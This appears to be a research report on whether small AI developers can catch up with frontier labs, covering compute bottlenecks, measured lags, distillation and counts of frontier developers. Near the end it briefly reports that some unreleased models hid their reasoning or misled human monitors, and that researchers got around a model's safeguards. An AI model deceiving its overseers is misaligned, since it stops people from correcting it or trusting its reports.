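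Reaching that limit takes a lot of compute. As agents learn to do more tasks, a developer has to spread the same chips over more work, so each task gets fewer agents. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of tasks agents can do, from efficiency, the work they do per unit of compute. In simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware, efficiency was the tighter limit 80% of the time. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the real limits for a small team are lower.

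### What the labs' own spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies have responded to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function implies

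ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line relating compute per worker to the relative price of labour. The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

This treats a unit of compute as equally useful in any year. But as models grow, a test at close to full scale takes more compute. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, in which the input is not compute but the number of experiments near the size of the best models:

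E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

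The contradiction comes from measuring two different prices. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their spending, as happens when two inputs are substitutes. But frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

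| Data used | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is generous for the last row, because 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute mild complements even in the first version.

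The data on research compute are the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

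The assumption that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute is especially damaging to the second version, because the regression already controls for training compute. The estimate therefore reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices and contains almost no information about experiments. I would not choose between the two versions on this evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, perhaps with agents in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

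### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Most of the theoretical work is about whether a lab could keep speeding up its research with a fixed stock of chips. A small team that can't raise more money is in much the same position, but with fewer chips.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the optimistic case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought. Their example is an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up.

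Eth and Davidson summarise this as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1. Their best guess from past data is 1 to 4, but labs' compute was growing throughout that period. With fixed hardware they lower the range to 0.5 to 2, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before, while at 2 it would take about 30% less time.

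They expect AI researchers to get more from each chip. Agents could remove bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around an existing model. And they could learn from smaller tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But it is easier to predict how a known training method will scale than whether a new one will beat it.

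AI lab researchers expect large gains, but far smaller than the increase in labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former lab researchers and asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

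In the production function with a = 0.5, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity between 0.5 and about 0.93. So these researchers think of labour and compute as complements, though possibly weak ones. The interviewers spoke to only a few researchers, drawn from their own professional networks, in March 2024, before agents could do much research. The scenario also included free compute to run the AI copies, which a small team can't count on.

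Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar range by a different method. When the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits how fast research can go. Estimates from manufacturing put the elasticity at about 0.7, which would limit progress to five or six times its present pace even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The paper calls this limit implausibly low, and its guess for the elasticity in AI research is between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the maximum is about 32 times the present pace.

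There are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure. It comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. It also reflects the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. In a survey the note cites, the median estimate from eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. But even a weak bottleneck means a small team needs much more labour. In the earlier illustration, the team needs 10 units of labour to match the lab's old output if the elasticity is 1, and about 81 if it is 0.83.

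### Large tests, waiting and coordination

Sceptics reply that many ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. A researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, identifies one crux of the debate as whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

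Some data support the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and others that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, effective compute is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If a lab and a team both have more good algorithms than they can use, and the lab has ten times the compute, its lead in effective compute is 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

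The pattern may partly reflect what labs have looked for. They have been training ever larger models, so they have had reason to search for methods that suit large models. A team with fewer chips would search for methods that suit its own scale, and Magic's cheap pretraining runs suggest that such methods exist.

Forethought's note on bottlenecks also replies that the number of experiments isn't really fixed, because a developer can run twice as many at a given level of capability when algorithms become twice as efficient. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these get larger as the frontier advances. But the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade and algorithmic progress did not slow, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. This doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because labs also hired many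 more researchers in those years.

The sceptic's answer is much weaker when the team is trying to match a fixed level of capability. The target model stays the same size, or shrinks as methods improve, so the team can run more full-scale tests every year.

Time is a separate constraint, because a training run can take months and the next generation of agents isn't available until it ends. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still provide ten times as much effective compute. A small team has less room to do this, because with a tenth of a lab's chips the same run takes about ten times as long.

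Adding researchers also eventually stops helping. Trammell (2026) gives two reasons in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

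Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment mostly found the same ideas, which suggests this is already a problem. Trammell proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

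These limits should help small teams relative to labs, although people usually cite them as an objection to very fast progress. Many economic models assume that the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to some power below 1. If that power were 0.5, a lab with ten times a team's research effort would progress only about three times as fast. If there is a maximum number of agents that anyone can use productively, the lab will reach it first.

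### When automation narrows the gap

Full automation moves the lab's lead in research towards its lead in compute. This narrows the gap for teams that are shorter of staff than of compute, such as a startup with 20 people and a billion dollars, but widens it for a group of hobbyists. If the hobbyists have 1% of a lab's labour but only a ten-thousandth of its compute, the lab's lead at an elasticity of 0.5 is about 5,000 to 1 before automation and 10,000 to 1 afterwards. The hobbyists get more done than before, but they fall further behind the lab because their own labour, where they were less outmatched, now matters less.

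Real compute gaps are larger than the 10 to 1 in the illustration. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's in the periods that Denain and Wu compared, and both companies are much bigger than a small team. Mirendil spent less than $10 million on compute for its first model, about one five-hundredth of OpenAI's figure.

As long as agents need experts to direct them, their effect on the gap between small teams and frontier labs depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. If the two are complements, a lab soon has more ideas than it can test, so extra agents help it less than they help a team short of labour. If they are substitutes, the lab's larger staff can direct more agents, so its lead grows. The interviews and Forethought's estimate both suggest that labour and compute are weak complements, so agents are probably already narrowing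 the gap slightly for well-funded teams.

Two feedback loops could widen the gap between small teams and frontier labs again. First, a lab that builds better agents can use them to build the next ones before anyone else has access. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that this progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate about 9% from Anthropic's staff survey, which probably overstates the gain, but they expect the figure to rise. Second, better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A small team would have to triple its own compute in a year to keep the same ratio to OpenAI's.

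A team aiming for a fixed-level match doesn't have to keep up that pace, but it would still be slow if it worked from scratch. In the illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, it would need five years to repeat one year of the lab's earlier research, even with unlimited AI labour. To catch up sooner, it has to copy what the lab has already shown to work instead of repeating most of that research.

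## How far behind the leaders do cheaper developers run?

Developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute release models that score as well as the best public models did three to eight months earlier. The best single estimate is probably six or seven months. Most of these developers are Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. The developers stay this close partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on outputs from the leaders' models. They have far more money than most small teams. A team with a few million dollars would probably be years behind if it built everything itself.

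### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Together, the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe mean that the largest developer reaches a new capability first. The others follow in order of size, as the price falls to what they can pay.

The price of training a model to a given level of performance has been falling about three- or fourfold a year. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which works out to a 3.2-fold fall each year.

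In more recent data from Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above the 126 of GPT-4 (March 2023), with less than a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a similar score fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, the cost fell by a factor of about four a year.

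At the more cautious rate of threefold a year, the time for a $100 million training run to fall to $1 million is

log(100) / log(3) = 4.2 years

| Yearly fall in cost | $100 million to $10 million | $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

The slowest rate may apply to hobbyists. Gundlach and others estimated the savings from better pretraining methods. Combined with the savings from cheaper chips, these come to about 3.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 2.1-fold at small scale. All these figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it.

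Meanwhile, if the lab triples its spending every year, the cost of its runs grows from $100 million to $10 billion over the same 4.2 years. The team can then match the lab's old model for $1 million, but the lab is spending 10,000 times as much.

A simple formula converts a difference in resources into a lag:

lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

R is the lab's effective compute divided by the team's, and g is the factor by which the lab's effective compute grows each year. If spending triples in a year and the cost of a unit of effective compute falls to a third, g is 9. OpenAI's plan to spend roughly three times its 2025 compute budget in 2026 is consistent with spending tripling.

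| Lab's advantage in effective compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.0 year |
| 100 to 1 | 2.1 years |
| 500 to 1 | 2.8 years |
| 10,000 to 1 | 4.2 years |

The lag stays constant only if the team's budget grows as fast as the lab's. With a flat budget, the team falls another six months behind every year.

### What the measurements show

The formula predicts a lag of about a year for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute. The measured lags are shorter. Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, and Chinese models with American ones. Two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the ECI for hacking and computer security. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,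 2026) has the most recent figures and uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis instead of the ECI.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
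| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and the frontier, cyber tasks | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the frontier, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, and the frontier | December 2026 | 177 days |

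The gap for Chinese models is easy to confuse with the gap for open-weight models. *AI 2027* predicted that China's best models would be six months behind by mid-2026. In its August update, AI Futures Project judged this about right because the ECI showed a gap of about seven months. Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023 is also seven months, while its four-month figure for 2026 is for open-weight models.

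The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so the test may count the two as level. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months.

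The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points between January and May, which is about seven months of progress on Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a powerful Chinese model until early 2027.

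But Kimi K3's lead in front-end coding did not extend to harder subjects. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. This suggests that Kimi K3 was a big step forward for open-weight models, but about as big as the trend predicted.

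### Why the true lag is probably longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. First, open-weight models appear to be tuned to public benchmarks, since they do relatively worse on private ones. Second, the index includes only models with enough public results, and the leading labs don't always release their best models.

The lag also depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises that combine many skills into a complete attack, it only performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI's result is consistent with it. A small team that relies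 on open-weight agents for long engineering tasks should therefore expect a lag at the longer end of the range.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability when the frontier is moving quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, matching a model Anthropic had released 93 days earlier, but Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. If open-weight developers needed more than 93 days to gain those 31 points, they would fall further behind.

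Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the lag over several years, because an old test may be too easy to separate today's models and a new one too hard to separate the models of two years ago.

Measurements don't clearly show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, which is some evidence of narrowing. But Epoch AI's average lag for general capability rose slightly, from 3 months to 4.

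Even a lag of six or seven months is short for a fixed-level match. In an October 2026 experiment included in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the time between a leading developer discovering a dangerous capability and less responsible actors obtaining it. On current measurements, defenders would often have about half a year.

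### Three ways to keep up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. The tenfold figure is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. It considers three ways to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

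Poorer developers have reason to be inventive, because a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small run and a shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable. DeepSeek, for example, developed a widely used reinforcement learning method and a way to reduce the memory a model needs. But most of a lab's compute goes to experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas, and some inventions save more at larger scale. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks richer labs are more likely to invent faster.

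Copying is cheaper than inventing, and knowing that something is possible helps a great deal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

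Even a developer that understood a new method the day it came out would need to train a new model. If that took three months, the leaders would make another three months of progress. Leading labs also learn from others by reading open research and hiring researchers from smaller companies. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps poorer developers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

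The third way, distillation, helps them most. In its original form, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives each possible next token. Outsiders who pay for access to a closed model usually see only its text, so they send it many tasks, collect the answers, discard the bad ones and train their own model on the rest. Epoch AI points out that calling this distillation is inaccurate, but people still use the name.

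A model can learn a lot from fairly little of a stronger model's output. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as the R1 distillation used.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much survives in a smaller student. It distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested them on AIME, an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

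| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps almost all of the teacher's score on MATH but loses about 30% of it on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saves several-fold compute across a broad range of abilities, rather than the orders of magnitude that MATH alone would suggest, and it calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so this sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation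 contributed.

Distillation cannot make a developer's model better than the teacher model, and the teacher's owner can limit access to it. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning. To reason well in many kinds of environment, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer still needs tasks, graders and compute for that training.

Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers probably can't make up the full tenfold disadvantage in compute, though an algorithmic breakthrough could change this. That fits the measured lags. With g at 9, a lag of seven months corresponds to a disadvantage of 9^(7/12), or 3.6-fold, so developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute are about as far behind as if they had just over a quarter of it. This rough calculation agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap several-fold.

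### Results since April

Magic's pretraining results are the best reason to doubt the conclusion about invention. On code, its estimated ninefold advantage over Meta's Muse Spark would nearly cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute. So a small specialist can apparently invent faster in its own field than some much larger companies.

It is less clear that Magic has invented better methods than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders cannot test those companies' base models. Magic's advantage was also in pretraining, and its finished model still trailed theirs on competition mathematics. Epoch AI had already allowed for much bigger savings from distillation in narrow fields than in broad ones, and Magic's results suggest the same is true of invention.

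Mirendil's run, in which agents worked from open-source examples without distillation, is more relevant to copying. Agents appear to have made it much cheaper to rebuild public methods. But developers still have to wait for the new model to train, and agents struggle when a method is hard to implement, as they did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

Neither company has shown that a poorer developer can overtake the leaders in every area. A team can save more by starting from an open-weight model, as Cognition did with Kimi K2.7. It then skips pretraining but starts as far behind the leaders as that model is.

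### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will eventually come close to expensive ones, even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. The reason is that each further increase in compute improves a model's predictions by less. Their argument is about models that predict the next token in a fixed body of text. A simplified version starts from a scaling law:

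loss = L₀ + A × C^(−γ)

C is effective compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the part that training can reduce, and γ sets how quickly it shrinks.

However much the lab spends, its loss can't go below L₀. The gap between the team's loss and the lab's therefore can't be larger than the team's distance from L₀, which shrinks every year as chips and algorithms improve. So the gap must eventually shrink towards zero, even if the lab's compute advantage keeps growing.

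For example, if γ is 0.15 and the team's initial reducible loss is set to 1, a lab with 100 times the team's compute has a reducible loss of 0.50, so the gap is 0.50. If the team's budget stays flat and the lab's triples every year, after 4.2 years the lab's compute advantage has grown to 10,000 to 1, but the gap has fallen to about 0.38. After another 4.2 years, the advantage is 1,000,000 to 1 and the gap is 0.22.

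The gap between the same two developers would widen on the ECI. In AI Futures Project's straight-line model of the index, a million-to-one advantage produces a gap three times as large, in points, as a 100-to-1 advantage. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether loss or something like the ECI better reflects what people care about. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that differences in loss do capture important differences in capability.

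Long tasks are a good reason to doubt this. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake makes it fail, the first agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the second more than a third of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the true difference is smaller, but small improvements in accuracy per step can still greatly improve an agent's success on long tasks.

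Labs also no longer train only on the fixed objective that the argument assumes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and developers can keep adding harder tasks, so there is no known equivalent of L₀. Base models with similar losses can also become very different finished systems, as Magic's mathematics test showed.

The argument also assumes that better algorithms help developers of every size equally, but Gundlach and others later estimated that small-scale training gains less from them. If that estimate is right, the small team's distance from L₀ shrinks more slowly than the simple model predicts.

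The measured lags show little sign of convergence so far, although Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's claim is about the long run. Their argument is most convincing for tasks where a better model would bring little benefit. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers with such tasks may not find it worth paying more for a better model. Pilz and colleagues point out, however, that in direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a lot.

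### The lag in the tools

A small team that uses agents to build its model also has older tools than the leading labs, which use their new models before anyone else can. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it six weeks later, on 7 April. A team that can't get or afford the best closed models has to use open-weight ones, which are months further behind.

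How much this matters depends on how fast agents are improving. Suppose a lab's internal agents make its engineers three times as fast, and the part of the speed-up above 1x doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates. Agents that are d months behind then give a speed-up of

1 + 2 × 2^(−d/5)

| Agents | Months behind the lab's | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's internal agents | 0 | 3.0x |
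| Public agents, released after six weeks | 1.4 | 2.6x |
| Open-weight agents, seven months behind the public ones | 8.4 | 1.6x |
| Agents that the lab withholds for a year | 12 | 1.4x |

A six-week delay removes fairly little of the team's benefit, while a one-year delay removes most of it. The numbers are only illustrative, since AI may help engineers at a lab more or less than it helps a small team.

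The delay may be getting longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of these models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

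An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one public sign of these models' strength. But Mills' account gives no benchmark scores, so it is impossible to say how many months ahead the internal models are.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it will stop releasing frontier models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Under one compromise being discussed, the companies would keep their most powerful models internal and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science or business. A small team could then buy the results of frontier AI in those fields, but would not get a general agent it could use to build its own model.

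Governments can restrict access too. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Such limits would add to Anthropic's own measures to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful with frontier model development.

If labs kept their best models internal, other developers could not use those models' outputs for distillation. The published lags would also become misleading, because they compare open-weight models with the best public ones. If the public frontier stopped moving, open-weight models could catch up with it within months and appear to have closed the gap, while the labs' internal models continued to improve. Small teams would still have the open-weight models, since nobody can recall parameters people have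 already downloaded.

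## How many actors could build a frontier-level system, and when?

By the end of 2029, between three and two dozen newcomers might be able to match the frontier of late 2026. Probably no more than one or two could match the frontier of 2029. Both figures come from multiplying several guesses, so they are more useful for showing what the answer depends on than as predictions. The closest published forecasts are of the number of large models, not the number of developers who could build them.

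### Forecasts of the number of large models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how many released models will have used more than a given amount of training compute. They wanted to know how many models laws with compute thresholds would cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their method has four steps:

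1. Project the total compute used for AI. One estimate has it growing 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning give the lower one three times as much weight, which makes about 4.1-fold.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.
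4. Draw models of random size until they have used up the compute, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

| Training compute above | Models by end of 2026 (90% interval) | Models by end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0 to 8) |

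When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, its intervals contained every actual count. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years and the intervals are wide.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps rising because it includes every earlier model and because a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes a smaller share of the world's compute each year. But in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far stays nearly constant, at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

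A simplified calculation shows why. Let T be the year's training compute and s the share of it that the largest run uses. Models within a factor of ten of that run get 0.9T between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses 39% as much compute as the largest, so

number of models = 0.9T / (0.39 × sT) = 2.3 / s

Total compute cancels out, and only the largest run's share, s, matters. Kumar and Manning assume s is between about 5% and 50%, with a middle value of 16%, which gives about 15 models. A share of 5% would give 46 models, and 50% would give five. The stable forecast therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about how concentrated the industry will be.

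Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives scenarios for 2030 that range from 3 to 56 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, it forecasts about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement adds little evidence.

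Later data roughly fit Kumar and Manning's forecast, which had a median of 45 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and another 22 that might be above that level. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months.

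Growth in chip sales is also consistent with the lower of Kumar and Manning's two growth estimates, which assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and that AI developers use a rising share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The largest training runs may be growing more slowly than forecast. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the median forecast has two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders may be unable to identify some larger runs. Labs may also have had less reason to attempt larger runs for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes growing doubts about scaling up pretraining after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people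 in February 2025.

### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. If there were still 2.75 models per developer in 2028, the median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP would mean 60 developers. The number would probably be much lower, since the companies already on the list keep releasing models.

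Most of those developers would also be far from the frontier. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. The think tank CNAS projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that frontier models could use about 1,000 times as much by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The forecast of about 15 models a year near the largest run is more informative about the frontier. If each developer releases two or three, there are five to eight developers near the frontier. Other counts are similar. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. Brookings says that California's AI safety law affects "only a handful of actors". The law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and has stricter rules for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

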